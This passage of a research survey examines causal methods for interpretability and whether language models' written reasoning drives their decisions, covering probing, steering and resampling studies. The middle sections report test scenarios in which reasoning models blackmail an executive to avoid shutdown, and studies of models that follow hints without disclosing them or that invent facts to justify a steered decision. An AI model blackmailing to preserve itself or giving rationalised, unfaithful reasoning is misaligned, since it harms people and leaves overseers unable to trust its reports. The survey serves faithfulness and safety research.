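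CircuitLasso's graph for GPT-2 contains such a chain, in which a feature for "-self" words appears in every layer from 8 to 12. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found a similar pattern in an image model. The strongest links joined the features with the most similar directions for all but three pairs of neighbouring layers.

Some apparent copies may come from averaging over tokens. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trained one autoencoder on all layers. Its features tended to be active at several layers across a large sample of tokens, but mostly at a single layer for any one token. A feature active at layer 8 on one token and layer 9 on another would look like a carried copy in CircuitLasso's averages.

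Exact copies also make it impossible to tell which layer a later feature reads from. Suppose A has the same value at layers 5, 6 and 7, and B at layer 8 equals A. A weight of 1 on any one copy gives the same prediction and penalty as a weight of a third on each. Yin and colleagues avoid this problem for autoencoder features by comparing only neighbouring layers.

Regression can produce false links when the autoencoder records a signal imperfectly. Suppose a signal S, with variance 1, passes unchanged to the next layer. The autoencoder records it at the current layer as A, which is S plus an independent error of variance 1/4. Another feature, C, is S plus independent variation of variance 1, and has no effect on the next layer. Regression without a penalty predicts S best by giving A a weight of 0.67 and C a weight of 0.17. C gets a weight only because it helps correct the error in A.

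### Features that correlate without influence

One attention head can predict another without influencing it. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) uses other heads to predict each head's keys, the vectors that help determine which tokens the head attends to. Five other heads explained about 76 percent of the variance on average. The best predictors were mostly in the same layer, where heads can't affect one another. In a randomly initialised model, one head explained less than 5 percent of another's variance, so training creates this similarity. CircuitLasso forbids links between parallel heads, but a shared source could also produce false links between layers.

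A feature can also track a property closely without having much effect. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found features in GPT-2 Small that were highly selective for a particular name as the answer in the name task. The more selective features tended to have less effect when removed (correlation −0.56), but this comes from only ten features and isn't statistically significant. The model was still right on 98 percent of prompts after fifteen selective features were removed together, which Munigety attributes to redundant pathways. Rewording the prompts roughly halved the average effect of removing a feature, although the features still responded strongly.

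Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in Gemma-2-9B. They compared the features a truth probe relies on with the features the model's true-or-false answer is sensitive to. Removing features that were in both groups changed up to 27 percent of answers, compared with 6 percent for features important only to the probe and 1 percent for random features.

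How often a feature is active doesn't reliably predict whether it is causal either. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026), rarely active features were more likely to be causal in three of four types of autoencoder, but less likely in the top-k type.

*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, by Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), reports the closest check on passive links between layers. In Pythia-160M, they looked for cases where a feature after layer 7 and a feature in layer 8's MLP output together predict a feature after layer 8. Activation statistics from 20 million tokens gave 262,735 candidates. When they removed the MLP feature from the running model, the predicted feature changed by at least two standard deviations in only 14.5 percent of cases. Many of the others may have weaker effects.

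Passive data can still help choose which links to test. Droste and colleagues also tested the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs of a layer 7 feature and an MLP feature. In 91.9 percent of these pairs, removing the layer 7 feature strongly changed the MLP feature.

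## A reason and a decision that give the same data in either order

CircuitLasso uses the known layer of each component to decide which way its arrows point. An investigator comparing a model's reason with its decision may not know which layer either one forms in. An invented example shows how little the investigator can then learn from the two variables alone.

A language model decides loan applications and gives one of four reasons each time. Reasons r1 (steady income) and r2 (low debt) support approval, while r3 (missed payments) and r4 (short credit history) support refusal. The model could work in either of two ways:

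- **Reason first.** The model picks one of the four reasons with equal probability, and the reason fixes the decision.
- **Decision first.** A fair coin settles the decision, and the model then picks one of the two matching reasons with equal probability.

Both produce the same probabilities:

| | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

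No method that uses only these two variables can tell the two models apart, however many runs the log contains, but an experiment can. If we force the reason to be r3, the reason-first model always refuses, while the decision-first model still approves half the time.

### Why the methods answer "reason first"

In the earlier log of two on/off signals with equal rates, swapping the names changed nothing, so the data gave no basis for choosing an order. Here the reason has four values and the decision has two, a difference that several methods use. The reason determines the decision but not the reverse, as with a number and its square. Comparing prediction errors, or only the extra bits, therefore picks the reason as the cause, but the total-entropy rule of Kocaoglu and colleagues again gives a tie.

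Their rule at least suits this kind of data, because reasons have no natural numerical values and the rule uses only the probabilities. The additive noise test needs numbers, and its result depends on which ones we choose. If we number the reasons 1, 2, 3 and 4, both directions pass, as they did for the threshold. If we change the 4 to a 5, the residual from predicting the reason is larger after refusals than after approvals, and the test identifies the reason as the cause. No numbering leads it to identify the decision as the cause, because the reason always predicts the decision perfectly.

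The accuracy of a method that always answers "reason first" equals the share of models that are reason-first. The problem gets worse as explanations become more detailed. A decision-first model with 50 stock excuses for each decision would need 5.6 extra bits to get from decision to reason, so comparing extra bits would favour the wrong answer even more strongly. Written reasons are nearly always more detailed than a yes or a no, whether or not they influenced the decision.

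### Adding a cue

Suppose the investigator now adds a sentence to a random half of the applications, saying that the applicant has just signed a permanent contract. This cue might act through the reason or through the decision:

| Model | Cue | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r1 : r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason first | Yes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 : 1 |
| Reason first | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 : 1 |
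| Decision first | Yes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 : 1 |
| Decision first | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 : 1 |

In both models the cue raises the approval rate from 20 to 80 percent, so the decisions alone still don't distinguish them. If the cue acts only through the decision, it can make approvals more common but can't affect which reason the model picks once it has approved, whereas if it acts through the reason, it can favour r1 over r2 among the approvals.

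The comparison needs a fair amount of data. With 100 runs of each kind, about 80 approvals would come from runs with the cue and 20 from runs without it. The gap between r1's shares in these two groups, 75 and 50 percent, would be only about twice its standard error.

A shift in the ratio of r1 to r2 rules out a cue that reaches the reason only through the decision. A fixed ratio is weaker evidence, because a reason-first model could still produce it if the cue happened to raise both reasons in the same proportion. That coincidence is less plausible for ten unrelated cues than for one.

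Even a shifted ratio doesn't establish that the reason came first, because the cue may affect the reason directly. Suppose the coin still determines the decision, and the cue raises the chance of approval to 80 percent. The model then writes a reason, and because the prompt mentions a permanent contract, it cites steady income in three out of four approvals. With the cue, the probabilities are now 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the same as in the reason-first model. One would also expect a made-up justification to show this pattern. A cue unrelated to income or debt would be safer, though it too might affect the reason directly.

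The test also depends on how the investigator records the reasons. If the investigator records only "for" or "against", r1 and r2 become the same value and the ratio between them can't be measured. The recorded reason then matches the decision in every run, with or without the cue.

### The same test in genetics

Geneticists have a well-developed version of the cue test. *Disentangling molecular relationships with a causal inference test* asks whether a gene's activity affects a clinical trait, and uses a nearby genetic marker as the cue. Parents pass on their variants at random, so the marker resembles the treatment in a randomised trial. Researchers infer that the activity causes the trait if four conditions hold:

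1. The marker is associated with the gene's activity.
2. The marker is associated with the trait.
3. The marker is still associated with the activity among individuals with the same trait value.
4. The marker is no longer associated with the trait among individuals with the same activity.

The shifted ratio in the loan example is condition 3, with the reason in place of the gene's activity. Condition 4 doesn't help there. The reason fixes the decision, so once the reason is known, the cue adds no information about the decision, whether the reason or the decision came first.

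*Identification of a Putative Quantitative Trait Gene for Resistance to Obesity* uses the test on mice to choose among three models. In the causal model, the gene variants affect the trait through the gene's activity. In the reactive model, the trait affects the gene's activity. In the independent model, the variants affect the activity and the trait separately. The decision-first model with a direct route from cue to reason fits none of the three, but it meets all four conditions, so the test would wrongly label it causal.

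Condition 4 becomes useful if reasons and decisions sometimes disagree. Suppose they match nine times in ten. In a reason-first model, a reason for approval leads to approval 90 percent of the time, with or without the cue. In a decision-first model, 97 percent of reasons for approval accompany an approval when the cue is present, but only 69 percent do when it is absent, because approvals are rarer without the cue. This comparison works even if the log records only "for" or "against" and the cue directly affects the choice between r1 and r2. But it requires accurate labels. If the model always matches its decision to its reason, and a grader mislabels one reason in ten, a reason-first model produces the same 97 and 69 percent.

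### Cues in real decisions

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searches for cues of this kind in hiring, university admissions and loan approval. In the loan task, a language model acts as a loan officer and decides 2,500 synthetic applications. The method reports concepts that significantly shift the decision but that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. Such a concept is upstream of the decision, but it could still act through the text by changing which other reasons the model writes.

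In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) looked for that route. They had Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, and changed only the name on each résumé to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. They fitted a regression that predicts the decision from the name and from which of 16 kinds of sentence appear in the reasoning. When they compared Black female with White male names, the sentences accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the name's effect, and the result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

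The regression can't show that the sentences carried the effect to the decision. In the loan example, the cue doesn't help predict the decision once the reason is known, so the same regression would attribute 100 percent of the cue's effect to the reason even when the decision came first.

### Sampling the same prompt many times

Reasoning models generate each token partly at random, and an investigator can use this randomness instead of a cue. Every run on a given prompt starts from the same internal state, including any decision or leaning already in it, and all later differences between runs come from the random sampling.

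In the loan example, a model that decides before writing would approve the same application every time, sometimes citing r1 and sometimes r2. If one application gets both approvals and refusals, something after the prompt must have made the difference. It might be the reasoning the model wrote, or only the last random draw, when the model samples the word "approve" or "refuse". An investigator can distinguish these by sampling several answers from each piece of reasoning.

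*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) did this for 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, generating five pieces of reasoning for each request and five final responses for each piece of reasoning. An automatic judge scored the responses from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores.

| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and reasoning |
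|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the reasoning text influences whether the model refuses. They are probably right, but the averages make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the first column pools up to 25 responses per prompt and the second only five per text. If a model complied in one run out of twenty regardless of the reasoning text, the average standard deviation would be about 0.18 over 25 responses and 0.09 over five. An effect of that size could account for much of the drop in the first three rows. It can't account for the 15-fold drop in GPT-OSS-20B, or for a group of prompts, found in every model, where the responses split almost evenly overall but nearly always agreed when they followed the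 same text.

When the responses to a prompt never vary, the test gives little evidence about whether the model decided before writing. As Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, it may instead decide while writing and reach the same result every time.

### Which sentence made the difference

Fixing the whole text also fixes any conclusion it contains, such as "I should refuse", so the text as a whole may have influenced the outcome even if the stated reasons did not. For each sentence, Macar and colleagues therefore keep the text before it, have the model write many new continuations from that point, and see how the outcomes change. Every continuation follows the same earlier text, so the sampler in effect assigns the next sentence at random.

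In the résumé experiment, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a refusal 99 percent of the time but had very little effect on the decision, because the earlier text had already determined it. But sentences calling the candidate overqualified lowered the chance of an interview. The kinds of sentence that appeared more often for one group of names tended to push the decision in the direction of the overall bias, though the correlation was weak (0.25).

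Macar and colleagues also applied the method to self-preservation as a stated reason. In a test scenario, an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes blackmailed him, and their reasoning sometimes included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Models often repeat an idea after someone deletes it, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the text. Removing the survival sentences this way barely changed the distribution of outcomes. The KL divergence was 0.001 to 0.003, which for two equally likely outcomes means a shift of at most about four percentage points. Removing sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

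The figure for plans may be inflated. Keeping only runs in which an idea never returns partly selects for their outcome, since a run that never mentions a blackmail plan is unlikely to end in blackmail. The same selection would tend to exaggerate the effect of the survival sentences, so the finding that their effect is small is more convincing. Macar and colleagues caution that they studied only the text, so the network could still have a drive for self-preservation that doesn't depend on those sentences.

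### Taking the cue away and keeping the text

Resampling can also handle a cue that affects the answer directly. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They picked 40 questions on which the hint made the model give the hinted answer more often, by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then put the first few sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations.

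The model gave the hinted answer more often than without those sentences, and the rate usually rose gradually as more of the text was moved across. The prompt no longer contained the hint, so only the text could have caused the increase. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which a hint biases many small steps instead of producing an answer that the model then justifies. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, was 30 percent less common in their hinted texts. But they chose texts that had ended in the hinted answer, and moving such a text across would probably raise the rate of that answer even if no hint had shaped it. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much of the hint's usual effect passes through the reasoning.

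*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) instead keeps the question the same and inserts the hint at the start of the model's own reasoning. Any systematic change in the answers must then come from the inserted text, though the model might only be copying a word from it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) considers this possibility for a navigation model. Replacing the model's reasoning changed its decisions, but the new text contained phrases such as "turn right", which the model could have copied. A second intervention, meant to rule out copying, had an effect of similar size.

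Inserted text can also have too little effect. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues added sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other texts hardly changed the rate of blackmail. When they resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the rate fell much further, in some cases to zero. When an edit has little effect, it may be because the edit doesn't fit the surrounding text.

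### Four causal structures of chain of thought

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, used edits to classify the causal structure of a model's behaviour on a whole task. Keeping the question itself fixed, they ran two tests:

- **Editing the reasoning.** They replaced digits in mathematical reasoning with random ones, or negated the last third of the statements in logical reasoning. For some tasks they also supplied fully correct reasoning.
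- **Editing the instruction.** While holding the reasoning fixed, they reworded the instruction (asking the model to act as a chef, say, instead of a maths teacher) or added "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer.

If an edit significantly changed accuracy, they drew an arrow to the answer. The two tests give four possible structures. The table also shows how often each occurred in this study and in a larger 2025 study, counting each combination of model and task once.

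| Structure | Reasoning affects answer | Instruction affects answer | 2024 (of 24) | 2025, ordinary models (of 30) | 2025, reasoning models (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Yes | No | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| Common cause | No | Yes | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Isolation | No | No | 5 | 8 | 1 |

Bao and colleagues regard the chain as ideal because the instruction then affects the answer only through the reasoning. GPT-3.5 behaved this way on school maths problems. Its accuracy was 74 percent with its own reasoning, 100 with correct reasoning and 2 with corrupted reasoning, and the false suggestion made no difference. On long addition, neither correct nor corrupted reasoning had a significant effect, but the false suggestion cut accuracy from 78 to 23 percent. Bao and colleagues interpret this common-cause pattern as "explaining", in which the model has a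 latent belief about the answer and writes steps to accompany it.

The addition result has another possible explanation. GPT-3.5 got 96 percent of six-digit sums right when it answered directly, compared with 67 percent when it wrote out steps. It may have written the steps first and then computed the sum from the question alone. The steps would then have no influence on the answer, even though the model hadn't computed the answer before writing them.

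### Reasoning models in 2025

In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with newer models. Reasoning models write a long "thinking" text before the visible steps, so the researchers edited the two separately. DeepSeek-R1 got 99.0 percent of three-digit multiplication problems right. Corrupting the visible steps lowered this to 65.2 percent, while corrupting the thinking text (98.8 percent) or adding a false suggestion (98.2 percent) had no significant effect. In the resulting chain, the thinking text could affect the answer only through the visible steps.

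Reasoning models formed a chain in 63 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent for ordinary models. Fu and colleagues attribute the improvement to reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained this way, each formed a chain on five of six tasks. Three smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output formed one on three of six, no better than an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

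When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way themselves, it went from one chain to four, but its answers did not come to depend more on its reasoning. The average effect of corrupting the reasoning fell slightly, from 61.2 to 58.7 percent of the largest possible effect. The extra chains appeared because the effect of false suggestions fell from 7.5 to 5.5 percent on the same scale. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) disputes that rewarding correct answers is enough. It measures the importance of reasoning by cutting it short at successive points and checking how much the predicted answer changes.

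The labels are fragile, because a missing arrow means only that the test didn't detect an effect. Fu and colleagues drew no arrow when corrupted reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 68.6 to 63.7 percent on a logic task with 204 questions, but they drew one when a false suggestion lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 99.6 to 97.8 percent on 500 sums. The two studies have four models and six kinds of task in common, and their labels differ in 7 of the 24 cases. For example, GPT-4's behaviour on school maths problems was labelled a chain in 2024 and isolation in 2025. The later study used only edits meant to lower accuracy, which may explain some of the changes.

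A chain also doesn't rule out an earlier decision. Suppose a model decides to refuse an application while reading it, writes r3 to justify the refusal, and then takes its final answer from what it has written. Changing r3 to r1 would change the answer, and a false suggestion added after the text was fixed might not. Both tests would indicate a chain, although the decision came before the reason. The four structures include only the written answer, not a decision made inside the network.

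*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) uses the probabilities a model gives each answer when it must respond without reasoning to approximate such a decision. The more these probabilities favoured one answer, the more often the model's reasoning then supported that answer. This is only a correlation, and easy questions could produce it because one answer would be obvious with or without reasoning.

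In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues replaced each of two models' reasoning with the other's, on questions where the new reasoning supported a different answer from the one the model would have given directly. Across four comparisons, the models followed the borrowed reasoning 38 to 51 percent of the time when their direct answer had been confident, and 57 to 83 percent of the time when it had been uncertain.

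## Decisions read from a model before it writes its reasoning

Wan and colleagues approximated an early decision by having the model answer without reasoning. Other researchers look for the decision inside the network. They record the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and train a probe to predict the model's eventual decision. The reasoning can't have influenced these earlier activations, so a successful probe shows that the outcome was already predictable, though it is harder to establish that the model had already decided.

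### Tool calls predicted before the first word

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a reasoning model calls a tool, such as a weather service, or replies in words. They tested two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. Each example contains a user's request and a list of available tools, which may be empty. In the first benchmark, When2Call, a tool call is the right response about 57 percent of the time. Otherwise the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that it can't help. The second benchmark combines two parts of BFCL, one with requests that the tools can handle and one with requests that they can't.

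The probe is a logistic regression trained to predict what the model did. Just before the first reasoning token, its AUC at the best layer was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. Its accuracy dropped when the reasoning was about 5 percent complete but was nearly perfect by the end. The probe's early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning in more than 80 percent of runs. In the others, the reasoning may have changed the decision, or the early prediction may have been wrong.

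### Steering towards and away from a tool call

To test whether this early signal affects the model's decision, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average activation before tool calls and subtracted the average before other responses. They added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations to push it towards a tool call, or subtracted it to push the model away from one. Each test used 100 new requests on which the unsteered model had made the opposite choice to the one being pushed. The table shows the percentage of decisions that flipped at the highest steering strength.

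| Model and benchmark | Away from a tool call | Towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7 to 79 percent. A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model.

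But the researchers steered the model at every token it wrote as well as in the prompt, so the steering could have changed the reasoning, or acted directly on the final choice, without changing any decision made beforehand. With reasoning switched off, steering at the same strength flipped only 18 to 29 percent of Qwen3-4B's decisions. If steering worked by changing a decision already made before the reasoning, switching the reasoning off should have made little difference. The extra flips with reasoning on probably came from steering hundreds of reasoning tokens.

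Steering may also have overturned mainly borderline decisions. On When2Call, Qwen3-4B's original reasoning averaged 537 tokens for the calls that steering later prevented and 208 for the calls it did not prevent. The original reasoning was longer for overturned decisions in all eight comparisons, though only negligibly in one.

### Invented reasons for a flipped decision

When a decision flipped, the average reasoning became between 5 and 102 percent longer. Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered responses and assigned each pair to a category. Adding up the flipped decisions on which both judges agreed gives these totals:

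| Main change in the steered response | Towards a tool call (161 flips) | Away from a tool call (88 flips) |
|---|---|---|
| Invents facts or user intentions | 108 | 4 |
| Notices a constraint, then dismisses it | 48 | 0 |
| Hesitates much more | 0 | 29 |
| Wavers between actions | 4 | 32 |
| Argues fluently for the new action | 1 | 23 |

In one example, a user asks the model to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool sets the volume. The unsteered model explains that it can't play songs, while the steered model sets the volume to 100. In another, a user wants a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton. The unsteered model searches for one, while the steered model notes that the user hasn't named a state and asks for more details.

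Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret the invented facts as rationalisation of a decision already made, but the design of the test could also explain them. When no tool fits the request, there is no honest argument for calling one, so a model steered towards a call has to invent something or ignore a constraint. A cautious reason for not acting is much easier to find. It is also possible that the invented fact came before the decision. Steering could have led the model to write that the volume tool would serve the request, and the model could then have acted on that claim. The judges knew which response was steered and in which direction, which may have influenced their labels too.

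### Early answers, and answers suggested by a hint

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* describes similar tests on five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none of them trained specifically for long reasoning. The models answered two-option questions, and the probe read the last token before the reasoning. The table averages the results over the five models.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning (percentage points) |
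|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 |
| Judging statements about sport | 0.910 | 9.4 |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 |

The probe was most accurate on the tasks where reasoning hardly helped. This makes sense if the models work out easy answers while reading the question and need the reasoning for harder ones.

Steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than steering along random perpendicular directions of the same length. Steering along the random directions still flipped up to about half of the answers, as guessing would, so some of the flips under the strongest steering came from damage to the models' reasoning. Some of the reasoning the steered models wrote included a false premise that supported the new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion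 didn't follow from them.

The paper argues that invented premises show the model's reasoning is intact, and that a wrong answer after true premises suggests the answer didn't depend on the written reasoning. The evidence for intact reasoning is mixed, since in a random sample of 200 judged responses, 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, while 47 had only a false premise. The wrong answers after true premises may have another explanation. The researchers also steered the answer tokens, which could have changed the answer directly. They acknowledge this and suggest switching the steering off before the answer.

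The same methods worked less well on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. The early probe was considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, where its AUC was above 0.9. Steering flipped hardly any answers on any task, even anachronisms. The paper suggests that training with reinforcement learning makes the answer depend more on the reasoning. But Esakkiraja and colleagues could accurately predict GPT-OSS-20B's tool calls before it began reasoning, so when a model decides may depend on the kind of decision as well as on the model.

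In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer already attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt's formatting. They counted a response as "motivated reasoning" if the hint made the model switch to the suggested option, and excluded responses that openly mentioned the hint.

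A probe applied before the reasoning predicted these switches with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. Mirtaheri and Belkin also tried to distinguish switches from cases where the model would have chosen the suggested option anyway. Here the early probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the whole reasoning, and a probe applied after the reasoning did better. These results are useful for monitoring, but the early probe may have detected uncertainty instead of a decision to follow the hint, since a hint can more easily sway a model that doesn't know the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin report no steering test and don't identify which features the probes use.

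Another of their probes identified which option the hint had suggested. For Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, its accuracy was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and 0.95 near the end. High accuracy at the start is expected because the hint was in the prompt. At the end of the reasoning, accuracy was high even when the model had rejected the hint, so the option a probe identifies isn't necessarily the one the model has chosen.

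### A decision that becomes readable at the end

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) could hardly read a reasoning model's decision with a probe before the model wrote its reasoning. The model, Qwen3-8B, follows a conversation among several people and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.664, barely above the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. The probe's AUC was still between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and was 0.976 at the end.

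By then, the model may already have written something like "I should stay silent", and the probe could have detected the effect of those words. The flat results up to the three-quarter mark are therefore better evidence that the decision formed late. Those results come from 196 short, reconstructed conversations. On full conversations, the early probe did modestly better than the text-only classifier, so some of those decisions may have begun to form earlier.

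Mendi and Bent also trained a version of Qwen3-8B to decide without reasoning. A probe predicted its decision from its activations on the prompt with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text alone. This model gives its decision in the next token, so its activations must already contain the decision by the end of the prompt. The result confirms that the probe can find a decision when one is present, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the extra training changed the model's weights. With reasoning switched off, the original model chose to speak on 98.9 percent of the occasions that called for silence, which left almost no variation for a probe to predict.

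### What else a probe can read

In a hypothetical example, the available tools fit the request in half of the prompts. The model calls a tool in 95 percent of those prompts and 5 percent of the others. A probe that detects only whether the tools fit would predict the tool call with an AUC of 0.95, even if the model makes its decision in the last sentence of its reasoning.

This explanation could apply to both tool benchmarks. An empty tool list in When2Call makes a call very unlikely, and the two parts of BFCL differ in whether the tools fit the request. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no text-only comparison, so we can't tell how much of the probe's accuracy comes from these properties of the prompt.

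Mendi and Bent show that a model can represent a lot about a situation before deciding what to do. In their data, an assistant might need to correct a fact, define a concept, supply data, identify a source or summarise a discussion. A probe applied before the reasoning identified which of these was needed 50.6 percent of the time, compared with about 29 percent for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, accuracy had fallen to 33.5 percent, while the decision itself had become easy to read.

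They used several controls to avoid mistaking such information for a decision:

- They compared the probe with a classifier that used only the prompt's words.
- They trained and tested the probe on prompts of the same kind, so it couldn't succeed by recognising where a prompt came from.
- They retrained it on shuffled labels to see what score chance alone could produce.
- They chose the best layer without using the test data.

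These controls reduce the problem but can't remove it. A classifier based on word frequencies misses much of what a prompt means, so a probe can beat it by reading that meaning. A stronger comparison would use a different language model to predict the decision from the prompt. Even then, we couldn't tell whether the probe had found a decision. The prompt fully determines the model's state before the reasoning, so anything a probe reads there, including a decision, is a property of the prompt. Such a property is a decision because of how the later computation uses it, and we can't observe that use from the early state alone.

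Questions that a model gets wrong help rule out the possibility that a probe is simply detecting the correct option. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, applied probes during Qwen3-8B's reasoning on multiple-choice questions. On the 102 questions the model answered incorrectly, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct answer 11.5 percent of the time. So the probe was not simply detecting the correct option, though it could still have been detecting which wrong option was tempting.

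During the reasoning, a probe may also detect the word the model is about to write. In a puzzle with several candidate answers, Han and colleagues applied probes to Qwen3.5-4B just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified that candidate 96.6 percent of the time. Another, trained to identify the final answer from the same activations, was right 22.1 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent by chance. Near the conclusion, probing could not identify the final answer sixteen tokens before the model wrote it, but did so 85.7 percent of the time one token before. To check that the final-answer probe could have detected the answer earlier, the researchers added a known signal for the correct answer to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised accuracy to 31.7 percent. The probe could still have missed a weaker signal or one in a different form.

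*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment as the point where the model's preference among the possible answers becomes stable. In arithmetic problems, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that the preferred answer usually became stably correct only near the end of the reasoning, although probes could read the carry digits more accurately from the prompt than from the reasoning. Asking the model afterwards doesn't replace either measurement because, as *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out, a model that says its number in a guessing game was 7 may not have chosen 7 until someone asked.

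### Predictable, represented and used

A probe that accurately predicts a model's decision before the model writes its reasoning shows only that the decision is predictable. The probe may be reading a property of the prompt that usually goes with the decision, even if the model's state doesn't yet contain the choice. If the state does contain the choice, that representation drives the outcome only if changing it changes the decision. Later layers may ignore the signal the probe reads, as in the earlier example of activations that predict refusals without causing them.

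*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared reading and steering in Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved at many points during training. It used six model sizes (160 million to 12 billion parameters), eight points in training and four kinds of short-answer task. From step 1,000 of 143,000 onwards, probes could read the target variable with an AUC of at least 0.990 at every size. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and compared the change in the model's preference for the designated answer with the change from adding random directions of the same length.

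In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage, the effect of pushing along the direction was within two standard deviations of the average for random directions. The effect was significantly negative in four combinations, all at or before step 2,000, and significantly positive in one. Chance alone would put about two of the 48 outside that range. This is strong evidence that pushing along a direction can have little effect even when the direction is easy to read.

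Xun's result is weaker evidence about early decisions because the probes predicted a label determined by the task, whereas those of Esakkiraja and colleagues predicted the model's own behaviour. At the start of the recorded training, the outputs of the three largest models distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.57. The probes were already nearly perfect, so they must have been detecting information in the prompt that the models couldn't yet use.

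The interventions were also very weak. The largest effect was a change of 0.016 in the log-odds of the answer, which changes its probability by at most 0.4 percentage points when there are two options. In the two largest models, random directions typically had about twice that effect, so a small real influence could have gone unnoticed. Xun reports that stronger interventions within the tested range made no difference, but each one acted at only one place in the network. Steering at many tokens, as in the tool-call experiment, might have worked better. A repeat on two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, gave similar but weaker results.

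Xun also reports that the variable's strength along the probe's direction increased up to 57-fold during training, while the steering effect stayed below 0.11 percent of that strength. This percentage is hard to interpret because it divides a change in the output score by the size of an activation.

An activation can also control what a model writes next with little effect on its decision. In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the layer 20 state just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate with the state from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate 70 percent of the time, but its final answer changed in 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent without the swap.

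A better test of early commitment would steer only the prompt's last token. If the decision still flipped, that would show the early state affects it. But that state could represent a reason for the decision instead of the decision itself. A representation of "these tools fit the request" would also predict a tool call, and changing it would change the outcome, perhaps by leading the model to write different reasoning. The "Baby Shark" example fits this explanation, since the steered model treated the volume control as a way to play the song.

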